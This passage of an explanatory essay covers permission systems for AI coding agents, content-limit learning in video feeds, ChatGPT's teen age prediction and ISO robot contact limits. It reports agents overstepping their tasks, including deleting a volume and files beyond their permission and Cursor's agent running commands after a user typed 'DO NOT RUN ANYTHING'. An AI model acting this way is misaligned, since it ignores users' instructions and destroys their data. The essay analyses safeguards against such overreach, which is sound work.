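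ConLeash aims never to allow a call that the standing rules don't cover, a goal called "no silent escalation", and to prompt the user less often over time. These aims conflict whenever the user answers a prompt. A rule for one exact file never permits more than the user saw, but the prompts continue as file names change. A rule for the whole computer stops most of the prompts but also removes most of the protection. Li, Khabra and colleagues let the user choose how broad each rule is. They reject predicting the user's answers from past ones, because a prediction can't guarantee that the agent will respect a safety rule.

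### How well lattice refinement works

Li, Khabra and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, and it made the right decision at 98.2 percent of steps. It let 98.3 percent of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4 percent of those that went beyond the user's permissions. But a language model wrote the sequences, and the correct answers came from simulating the consent process. The test therefore shows mainly that ConLeash applies its own definitions consistently.

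They also replayed 50 real sessions recorded by six developers. By the same definitions, 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and "always allow" caught none. Claude Code's Auto mode, which uses a model to rate the risk of each action, caught six. Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. It isn't designed to detect when an agent with permission to work in one project deletes a folder in another, as happened in one session.

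The guarantee against silent escalation depends on a language model, which translates each call into the four properties. If the model misclassifies a deletion as an edit, ConLeash treats the call as an edit. The translation also takes 4.7 seconds per call, while checking the rules takes about 0.008 seconds, although storing earlier translations could save much of that time. Users can't yet set some natural limits, such as a permission that lasts only for today.

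At PocketOS, permission to change web domains would not have covered deleting a volume, so ConLeash should have prompted Crane first. But the agent used a general-purpose command for sending web requests. If Crane had already given the agent broad permission to run such commands, ConLeash might not have prompted Crane.

### Rules written by people without software backgrounds

Users could also write their own rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this helps people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 US adults each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, which Yan defines as going beyond the assigned task. They included buying a $25 lounge pass,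 reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

| How the agent got permission | Participants | Overreach stopped | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model reviewed actions and referred some to the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The participant wrote rules beforehand | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

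After statistical adjustment, the participants' own rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The own-rules group included some people who were recruited later and not randomly assigned, but the results were similar without them.

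The rules did little to prevent overreach because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

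The model in the automated condition referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, so the 53.9 percent figure for that condition also reflects human decisions. Nearly all the overreach in the study went ahead because a participant clicked "allow".

Deleting the timesheet was the only permanent deletion among the seven. About 35 percent of the participants who were asked to approve each action allowed it, as did 36 percent of those with automated review. Among participants who had asked to decide on deletions case by case, 59 percent allowed it.

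Nobody in the study risked real files or money, and people may be more careful with their own. The categories were also broad, so "never delete" would have blocked a deletion that the tasks required. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though, because both actions that involved private information were overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category.

### What 200 approvals prove

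Suppose a user has approved 200 of an agent's actions and refused none. If the user would refuse a share $p$ of such actions, the chance of 200 approvals in a row is $(1-p)^{200}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

The 95 percent upper bound on the refusal rate is therefore about 1.5 percent, which is low but still allows for about 15 refusals in the next 1,000 actions.

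The bound applies only to actions of the same kind. If the 200 approvals cover several kinds of action, each kind needs its own bound:

| Kind of action | Approvals | Upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | 150 | 2.0% |
| Running a test | 45 | 6.4% |
| Changing a web domain | 5 | 45% |
| Deleting a backup | 0 | 100% |

An agent whose user has approved many file edits has good evidence that it may edit files. Further approvals of this kind would still give it no evidence about whether it may delete a backup.

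The calculation is also valid only if the user read every prompt. If the user read one in five and clicked "allow" on the rest, a record of 200 actions of one kind contains only about 40 real decisions, and the bound rises from 1.5 to about 7 percent.

### Fixed limits for what cannot be undone

Whether a refusal rate of 1.5 percent is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Participants in Yan's study spent about nine seconds on each prompt they got under their own rules. If an unwanted edit takes five minutes to undo, and at most 1.5 percent of edits are unwanted, a user who allows them all will spend at most 4.5 seconds per edit on average undoing mistakes, which is less time than answering a prompt takes.

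If an unwanted deletion instead loses the user 30 hours of work, the average loss at the same rate could be as high as 27 minutes per deletion, so the agent should keep asking. Prompts would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than one deletion in 12,000 were unwanted. Establishing that would take about 36,000 approvals without a refusal, and few users will ever approve that many deletions.

This is the main argument for letting agents learn permissions for actions that are easy to undo while fixing the limits on irreversible ones in advance. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, offer tokens limited to particular operations, and store backups separately from the data they protect. He also wants the companies' systems to enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore its instructions. He cites a case in which a user typed "DO NOT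 RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

A person watching the agent may be too slow to stop it. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, the agent would delete about 4,000 files in the nine seconds a person takes to answer a prompt.

Critics of fixed limits can reply that it is hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. On Railway, for example, customers could undo a deletion made in the dashboard but not the same deletion made through the API. Railway's employee had described API deletions as permanent, but the company later recovered PocketOS's data. Before that, it had been unable to tell Crane for more than a day whether recovery was possible.

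Software also makes mistakes when it sorts actions. Yan built a classifier that judges what a tool does from its name, description and accepted inputs. In simulations where a user had banned a whole category of action, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11 percent. Even a correct label may not help if the agent picks the wrong target. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss of the directory to a "variable collision", which suggests that the command itself may have been ordinary.

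Railway's 48-hour delay avoids much of this problem because it applies to every volume deletion, so nobody has to predict which ones customers will regret. But somebody has to notice the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss an old archive for months. A delay also can't undo a sent email, so the agent would have to ask before sending one.

If the agent treats every doubtful action as irreversible, it will ask for permission more often, and people tend to approve frequent prompts without reading them. Li, Khabra and colleagues asked 16 people how they dealt with such prompts. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to make them go away. In the same study, ConLeash let 42 percent of tool calls through under an earlier permission, which helps but still leaves many prompts.

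Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them careful. In Yan's study, participants with their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who were asked about every action, but they approved 67 percent of the overreach they were shown, while the other group approved 40 percent. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out actions that the rules had already settled, and Yan can't say what caused the difference. Participants felt about equally in control in all three conditions, so a user's confidence doesn't reliably show whether the prompts are working. Crane suggests making people type the name of the volume or confirm by text message, which would be harder to do without thinking, but neither study tested this.

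A fixed limit can also work without a prompt. If a token only permits changes to web domains, an agent can't use it to delete a volume, even if the user carelessly approves the deletion. But fixed limits also block useful actions. The "never" rules in Yan's study stopped 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the tasks required. A user would have to carry out the blocked actions by hand, which is reasonable for something as rare as deleting a backup but burdensome for sending email.

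## Content limits set for each person

A coding agent can ask before it deletes a backup, but few viewers would put up with a video feed that asked before every video. Most feeds instead show a video and infer from the viewer's reaction whether to show more like it. Such a feed learns that a viewer can't bear to watch surgery only after showing them some.

The feed also has to learn these limits again for each person. A manager's correction to a refund agent applies to every later customer, but one viewer's dislike of surgery videos is little help in predicting what the next viewer, who may be a nursing student, wants to avoid. If learning takes ten unwanted items per user, a service with a million users shows ten million unwanted items. Many of these violations do no harm, because someone who is tired of cooking videos loses only a few seconds. Others may do a lot of harm, such as showing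 crash footage to someone who recently survived a crash, yet the service may get the same click from both viewers.

### How well YouTube's buttons worked in 2022

YouTube has several controls for rejecting a recommendation. *Does this button work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the nonprofit foundation behind the Firefox browser, tested four of them with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to groups and, for most of them, added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube one of four signals or, in the control group, nothing.

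Research assistants then compared rejected videos with later recommendations and judged whether each pair was too similar. The table shows how much rarer these unwanted recommendations were than in the control group.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented | Remaining out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
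| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

The control group was necessary because recommendations change anyway. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that videos similar to a rejected one became rarer over time, while the effect of the buttons stayed about the same. Simply comparing recommendations before and after would have made that decline look like an effect of the buttons.

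The percentages in the table are relative, and the absolute rates depend on which video pairs one counts. Tubefilter (2022) gives rates of 39 percent for the control group and 28 percent for removal from watch history, a relative reduction of about 28 percent. These are shares of the video pairs that the assistants assessed, though Tubefilter describes them as shares of participants. Most of the assessed pairs came from a sample in which similarity was unusually likely. Across all pairs, the control group's rate was only about 2.3 percent.

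Even at 2.3 percent, about 120 later recommendations would resemble each rejected video. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 of the volunteers rejected at least one video. It analyzed 163 million pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, from 30,314 rejections, or about 5,400 recommendations per rejected video. Viewers saw each recommendation as a title and a still image, which is milder than watching the video but may be enough to upset someone.

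One participant removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from the watch history. YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories for months, and eventually recommended the same video again. Even after people gave the clearest instruction, asking YouTube not to recommend a channel, about 0.1 percent of their recommendations still came from that channel, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group. Mozilla could not rule out that some of these people had watched the channel again after finding it through a search.

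YouTube objected to how the study defined a similar video. A spokesperson quoted by 9to5Google said that the controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, and that the study did not account for how YouTube's systems work. The disagreement is about how much one rejection should filter out, much like the disagreement over how much a user permits by clicking "always allow".

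Some of the study's examples support YouTube's objection. One participant rejected a Fox News segment about Justin Trudeau, and the study counted a later segment about transgender people, from the same show, as a bad recommendation. In another pair, a participant rejected live webcams from Ukraine and then got a video about the removal of dead soldiers. That person may have wanted to avoid the war altogether or may just have found webcams dull. Mozilla accepts that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic for good, but replies that YouTube offers no other tools for avoiding unwanted recommendations. The objection makes the 11 percent figure a weaker measure of whether the button works, but it also confirms that viewers had no button for blocking all war footage.

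### Later tests with automated accounts

The same kind of button worked much better in a test with automated accounts. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had software agents watch videos on one topic until it filled their YouTube homepages, then try to get rid of it. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88 percent of the unwanted homepage recommendations, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

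The gap between 88 and 11 percent probably comes from how people use the button. The agents did nothing but click it repeatedly on a single topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and might reject one video and move on. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 percent of participants didn't know the button existed.

In a more recent test on TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave each account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account watched 25 videos from a search and then every video on its topic among the next 200 in its feed. By then, 38 to 45 percent of the feed was on the topic. The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts to test different reactions from the same starting point.

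In a first experiment, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got an average of 61 in the next 200 videos. Accounts that skipped them got 32, and accounts that marked each one "Not Interested" got between nine and ten, 84 percent fewer than the accounts that kept watching. An untrained account got about as few, so the button worked. But each account that used it still had to see and reject nine or ten cooking videos, roughly the ten unwanted items assumed above. A person would also first have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press.

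Kaplan and colleagues then let some accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when one of these accounts got significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

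Most people would want a feed to bring cooking videos back when they watch one again. The same behaviour is a problem for someone trying to give up betting, because the feed responds to a moment of weakness as if it were a change of mind. Five runs per topic are too few to show how common this is, and real viewers also like, share and search.

Watch time is a poor guide to what people want. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, studied a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Users watched about the same proportion of a video's length whether or not they reported it. Explicit rejections are better evidence, but they are rare. Even among users who reported something that month, 60 percent reported fewer than one video in 1,000. About 8 percent of these users later saw a video they had already reported.

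### A filter with a guarantee

De Toni and colleagues wanted to guarantee users a limit on unwanted content, regardless of how the feed makes its recommendations. They used conformal risk control, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The method needs calibration cases, which here are earlier recommendation lists with a record of the items the user flagged. The loss for a list is the share of its items that the user flagged, so it lies between 0 and 1.

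The filter removes every video whose score is below some threshold, and a higher threshold makes it stricter. For each threshold, the method works out the average loss $R$ that the $n$ calibration cases would have had. It then picks the mildest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable average loss. The second term allows for the next user, whose list is still unknown, by assuming that every item in it will be unwanted. With few calibration cases, this allowance takes up most of the limit. For an $\alpha$ of 0.10:

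| Calibration cases | Highest average loss allowed in them |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.053 |
| 99 | 0.091 |
| 999 | 0.099 |

With 99 cases, for instance, $0.99R + 0.01$ must be at most 0.10, so $R$ can be at most about 0.091. With nine cases, the allowance alone is 0.10, so the filter must not let through any flagged items. With fewer than nine, no filter can pass the test, so the method falls back on the strictest setting.

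The guarantee holds if any of the $n+1$ cases (the $n$ calibration cases and the new one) could equally well have been the new one. Suppose somebody knew all $n+1$ lists and chose the mildest filter that kept their average loss within $\alpha$. Since each list is equally likely to be the new one, the expected loss on the new one would also be within $\alpha$. The real method has to choose a filter without the new list, so it counts that list's loss as the largest possible and always picks a filter at least as strict. The proof doesn't depend on how good the scores are, but with bad scores the filter has to remove more.

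### What the average leaves out

The guarantee limits only the average over users, so it gives any one user very little protection. If nine users out of ten see nothing unwanted and everything in the tenth user's list is unwanted, the average is 0.10. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average also runs over the calibration data. A company that happens to draw unrepresentative calibration data may therefore keep using a filter that exceeds the limit even when averaged over all its users.

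The loss also counts every flagged item equally, whether the user was bored or horrified, and leaves out anything upsetting that the user didn't flag. Most users rarely flag anything, so the true share of unwanted videos is probably higher than the share the method controls.

Another difficulty is the requirement that a stricter filter never increase the loss. De Toni and colleagues argue that removing items cannot increase it, which is true of the number of unwanted items but not of their share. Suppose a user would flag only the highest-scoring video in a list of four. The unwanted share is 25 percent, but it rises to 100 percent if the filter removes the other three. A standard repair is to count, for each threshold, the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, though this can make the filter very cautious. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*,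 proves guarantees for losses that can rise and fall, provided the method for choosing the filter is stable enough.

In this example, the only filter that meets a limit of 10 percent removes everything. De Toni and colleagues therefore replace the removed videos with ones the user has already seen and not reported. This still carries some risk, because people sometimes report a video only on the second viewing. When the researchers allowed any unreported video as a replacement, unwanted content exceeded the limit. It stayed within the limit when they excluded videos that the user had skipped without watching.

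They tested the method on records of 5,657 Kuaishou users, with lists of 20 videos. Unwanted content fell by at least the target amount for every target and every scoring model they tried. The recommendations got worse as the target became stricter, and the decline was much larger when the filter removed videos than when it replaced them. Getting rid of all unwanted content meant removing or replacing every new video. The results come from past user records, so they don't show how users would react to a feed full of videos they had already seen.

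All users in the test shared one threshold. The minority who report a lot had a large influence on it, so the filter was stricter than necessary for everyone else. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each user who has provided enough data. For users who flag about one video in 1,000, however, a useful limit would be around 0.001, and the formula's allowance for the next case is that small only with at least 999 calibration cases. At 20 videos per case, that is nearly 20,000 videos, or more than four months of viewing for the median user in the Kuaishou data. A service can therefore give a strong guarantee about its users as a group long before it can give one to a particular person.

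### Starting from the typical user

Another way to reduce the harm done during learning is to start with information the service has about people in general. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) describe PRISM, a system that hides hateful comments according to each user's sensitivities. Each user's profile sets thresholds for ten aspects of a comment, such as insult, violence and dehumanization. Language models score a comment on these aspects and compare the scores with the profile to determine whether to hide the comment.

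A new user's thresholds are the population medians. The system's confidence in the personal profile after $n$ interactions is

$$\kappa = \min\left(\frac{n}{100},\, 1\right)$$

After 35 interactions, for example, confidence is 0.35, and the system instructs its models to give weight to population norms in ambiguous cases. From 100 interactions on, it relies on what it has learned about the user.

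When the user flags a comment, every threshold above the comment's score moves down towards that score, by 30 percent of the gap at first and by 10 percent once confidence is full. Suppose the median threshold for violence is 0.6, but a user finds comments with a score of 0.3 distressing. After the user flags five of them, the threshold is about 0.35. It gets closer to 0.3 with each further flag but never reaches it, so by the formula alone, comments like these would stay visible, though the models that make the final decision may hide them anyway.

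The rule can also change thresholds for the wrong reasons. If a user flags a comment that scores 0.8 for violence and 0.1 for insult, the violence threshold stays at 0.6, because 0.8 was already above it, while the insult threshold drops to about 0.45. The filter becomes stricter about insults because the user objected to violence. PRISM also raises a threshold when a user doesn't flag a comment that scores more than 0.1 above it. This treats silence as a sign of tolerance, which the Kuaishou records suggest it usually isn't.

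Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on comments that volunteers had rated for hatefulness, using the ratings of 100 people as stand-ins for users. PRISM scored 81.5 percent on a standard measure of accuracy that gives hateful and neutral comments equal weight, compared with 61.8 percent for a single filter for everyone. It caught 750 of the 752 comments that these people considered hateful, but also hid 311 of the 950 they considered neutral, or about a third.

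Each person had rated at most 25 comments, so the researchers could follow the learning only up to 22 interactions. The figure of 100 comes from their internal testing. Personal profiles did better than the single filter after only two ratings, which is encouraging for new users.

### Whom the defaults fail

A median works well for people near the middle, but it doesn't reflect how far everyone else is from it. If 95 percent of users tolerate violence up to 0.6 and the other 5 percent only up to 0.2, the median is 0.6, just as it would be without the sensitive group. People in that group can then correct the default only by seeing what they wanted to avoid. They may include people who have survived an assault or who belong to a group that attracts a lot of abuse, so most of the work of correcting the system falls to the people whom exposure would hurt most.

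The median can also drift away from sensitive users. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people shape their recommendations, 12 participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations no longer suited them or became repetitive. If people who find a service upsetting leave it, the median tolerance of those who remain rises, and the next sensitive user starts with a worse default.

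Gajewska and colleagues report that the benefits were equal across age, gender and racial groups, but they give no breakdown. Even equal average gains would not show how much a sensitive user sees before the profile adapts, which is what matters for that user.

A service could start from a strict default instead, such as the threshold that satisfies 95 percent of users. Most users would then see too little, and they would have trouble correcting the filter because they wouldn't know which comments it had hidden. The service could replace each hidden comment with a label such as "hidden: violence", so that users could relax the filter without unwanted exposure. Tolerant users would have to click a few times to see more, but sensitive users wouldn't have to see the comments.

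### Learning whom a limit covers

For some groups, a service can write the limits in advance and learn only who belongs to the group, so no member has to see restricted material before the limits apply. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI places people in this version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The restricted content includes graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The chatbot also must not use romantic language or imply that it is conscious.

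The system still has to work out who is a teenager. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the account's age, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. The age estimate can override a date of birth the user gave earlier, and it can change, so an adult may be moved into the teen version after months of ordinary use.

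When a user's age is uncertain or the system has too little information, it applies the teen protections. An adult in the teen version keeps the account and can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the person is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and stops making age predictions for that account.

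OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are not perfect, but neither the help page nor the two announcements give error rates. Even low error rates could affect many people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 percent of them under 18, and its system recognizes 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would miss 1 million minors and restrict 4.5 million adults, who would make up a third of the users in the teen version.

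### Comparing the two errors

An adult placed in the teen version of ChatGPT loses some content and features, and may have to give up some privacy to get them back. The harm to a minor placed in the adult version may be much greater. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) describes 2025 tests in which a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury.

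The right default depends on how much worse the second error is. If missing a minor does 20 times as much harm as restricting an adult, a service that wants to minimize expected harm should restrict an account whenever the probability $p$ that it belongs to a minor satisfies

$$20p > 1 - p$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 4.8 percent. Defaulting to the teen version in cases of doubt is therefore reasonable even when the user is probably an adult. OpenAI has said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. Critics could fairly answer that the factor of 20 is a guess, and that an adult who needs frank information about self-harm or eating disorders may also come to harm if the chatbot avoids the subject.

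Adults who lose features by mistake have a reason to appeal, and the appeal corrects the error. Teenagers who get the adult version by mistake have every reason to keep quiet, as customers do when a refund agent overpays them. If a company measured its errors by counting successful appeals, it would count only the errors that affect adults. It might then loosen the system and miss more minors, and its figures would not show the change.

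A system can learn whether a limit covers someone more easily than it can learn what limits a particular adult needs. Each person has only one age, which a document can prove, but no document shows what will distress them. However, a mistake about age affects every protected topic at once, whereas a feed that misjudges how someone will react to content about surgery may still filter content about war correctly. Group limits also overlook individual needs. A 30-year-old recovering from an eating disorder may need the same protection from diet content as a teenager, but a limit based on age will not provide it.

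### Asking people first

Services could ask people about such needs. Becca Ricks, a co-author of Mozilla's study, says in Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations* that it is somewhat paternalistic to infer preferences from behaviour when a platform could simply ask.

Answering 30 questions about sensitive topics at five seconds each takes a new user two and a half minutes, or about 42,000 hours for a million users. If the answers prevent ten unwanted items per user, avoiding each one takes 15 seconds. That is worthwhile for footage that could trigger a panic attack but not for cooking videos, so a service should ask only about topics that often cause real distress.

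People may not answer carefully, though. In Yan's study, people writing permission rules for a software agent mostly chose to decide later. Some people don't know what will upset them until they see it, and a list of 30 topics will leave out somebody's fear. But learning from reactions also takes effort from users. One participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* watched a long video to the end, then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Better design can reduce the work. When Mozilla added a one-click button to YouTube, feedback roughly doubled, from 23 to 50 responses per 1,000 videos, excluding the few people who gave feedback most often.

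After a user states a limit, the service still has to recognize the content it covers. Kaplan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, to identify videos on each topic from their descriptions and hashtags, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. A filter with the same miss rate would let through about one in five surgery videos to a user who had asked for none. Newer models that can watch the videos should do better, but the user would still see the first one the filter missed.

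A list of topics that somebody wants to avoid is also a privacy risk. It may reveal a miscarriage, an addiction or an assault, and leaking it or selling it to advertisers could do more harm than the videos would have done. Learning from behaviour doesn't remove the risk, because a feed that has learned to leave out baby videos holds much the same information, which the user never chose to give. Users face a similar choice with age estimation. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their age estimated from their conversations if verification is available to them, but only by showing Persona their face or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

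People could share the work of setting limits. Gajewska and colleagues worry that personal filters shift the work of staying safe from the platform to the victims of abuse. They propose that platforms keep enforcing basic standards for everyone and let users subscribe to profiles written by civil society organizations they trust. De Toni and colleagues suggest that friends or communities could pool their reports of unwanted content. If a service needed ten unwanted exposures to learn each person's limits, a million users would have ten million in total. If those users fell into 100 groups whose members all had the same limits, and the service needed only ten exposures per group, the total would be 1,000. Real groups would be much less uniform, and joining one for survivors of assault reveals about as much as a list of topics does. People whose limits match no group's would still have to teach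 the service themselves.

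## Limits fixed by law and standards before sale

Researchers measured how much pressure volunteers could take before feeling pain, and standards bodies turned the results into limits for every industrial robot that works beside people. These robots therefore do not have to learn by trial and error how hard they can press on a worker's chest before it hurts, though they may still have to learn other things, such as the weight of a load.

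Regulators also decide in advance what medical devices, machines and some AI systems may continue to learn after sale. They may set the limit itself, a range within which the system can change, or a procedure that the manufacturer must follow to change it.

### Measuring where pain begins

Much of the research on robot contact came from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, nobody can rule out collisions when a robot and a person work together, so the aim is to keep the strain on the person low and tolerable. DGUV's research institute first searched published injury data and set provisional limits. It then worked with the medical faculty of the University of Mainz to map pain thresholds across the body.

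The Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They pressed a small angular plunger against each point with slowly increasing force until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain. In later experiments, DGUV and the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation also measured how people respond to impacts, partly by swinging a pendulum against the forearm.

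The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It gives each region of the body a maximum force, based mainly on the injury data, and a maximum pressure, based on the volunteers. If a robot clamps part of a person, the force may reach 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the chest, about the weight of 6.6 and 14 kilograms. The specification doubles the chest limit to 280 newtons for a brief bump, but makes no such allowance for the face. The doubling is consistent with *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), which says that people can typically take about twice as much force in an impact as in a clamping contact before it hurts.

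The pressure limit matters because the same force hurts more through a corner than through a flat surface. On the breastbone the limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre, so 140 newtons through one square centimetre is too much, even though it is within the force limit. Some tools are dangerous at any useful force. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a weak, force-limited robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife.

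InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot systems, includes the contact limits. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the catalogue entry for the older specification, still lists that specification as published but due for revision. The specification covers only industrial robots, so it does not apply to a delivery robot in a hospital, although ISO suggests that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

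### From a force to a speed

By the time a robot can measure the force of a collision, it has already hit somebody, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 does this by treating the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. The spring absorbs the energy of the collision, and the force is greatest when it is fully compressed:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

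Here $v$ is the speed at which the robot and the person meet, $F$ is the maximum force, and $\mu$ combines the robot's effective mass $m_R$ with that of the body region, $m_H$:

$$\mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. Under the force limit of 280 newtons, a robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms may move at up to 0.58 metres per second. If it picks up another 10 kilograms, the maximum falls to 0.47 metres per second.

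The force limit is the same for every robot, but the permitted speed depends on the load. A robot that has to estimate its load can therefore calculate a safe speed without testing one on a person. If it underestimates the load, however, it will move too fast.

### One limit for every worker

A single limit cannot fit everybody. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) follows ISO/TS 15066 in taking the third quartile of the volunteers' results as the representative value, so three quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below it. Limits set this way are too loose to prevent pain for most people, while the robot could press harder on the remaining quarter without hurting them.

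The volunteers in the 2022 experiment began to feel pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits but could bear more than the limits allow. Minor bruising was very rare, even among those who reached the most they could bear. This supports Nelson Shea's description of the limits as conservative with respect to injury. It is less reassuring for a robot in a care home, because a frail resident may bruise at a pressure that does not harm a healthy adult.

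The thresholds also depend on the type of contact. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, studied how pain varies with the size of the object, the part of the body and the depth of the tissue. They want to build a dummy that can stand in for people when manufacturers test robots. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so *Evaluation of force pain thresholds* covers only two places on the body.

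Standards are slow to change as well. *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, gives June 2025 as the start of work on a new document about contact thresholds. ISO had published the first set more than nine years earlier.

A robot could in theory learn each worker's threshold, but only by hurting each worker. Testing 200 employees of one factory at 29 points would take 5,800 painful contacts, twice as many as one test per point on the 100 volunteers in Mainz. Those volunteers had agreed to be tested, and a researcher controlled the plunger. A common limit is also one that anyone can check. DGUV's institute has built a measuring device that yields to an impact much as a person would, so a company can test a workplace before anybody works there. Because the limits are maximums, an employer can always run a robot more gently for a worker who needs it.

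### Planning a medical device's changes in advance

The threshold for pain changes little from year to year, but the best way to detect heart failure may change with every new set of patient records. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to an authorized medical device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the change before the manufacturer makes it. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to change over time.

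The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. Under the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts. One of the agency's examples is intensive care software that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The invented figures below show how a plan for this software could work.

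1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. The test might use recordings of 400 emergencies, of which the current version detects 380. A new version must detect at least 380 and raise fewer false alarms.
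3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Fewer false alarms should make nurses more likely to respond to real ones, but the retrained software might do worse for a group that is rare in the recordings, such as young adults. The manufacturer could respond by adding a separate test for that group.

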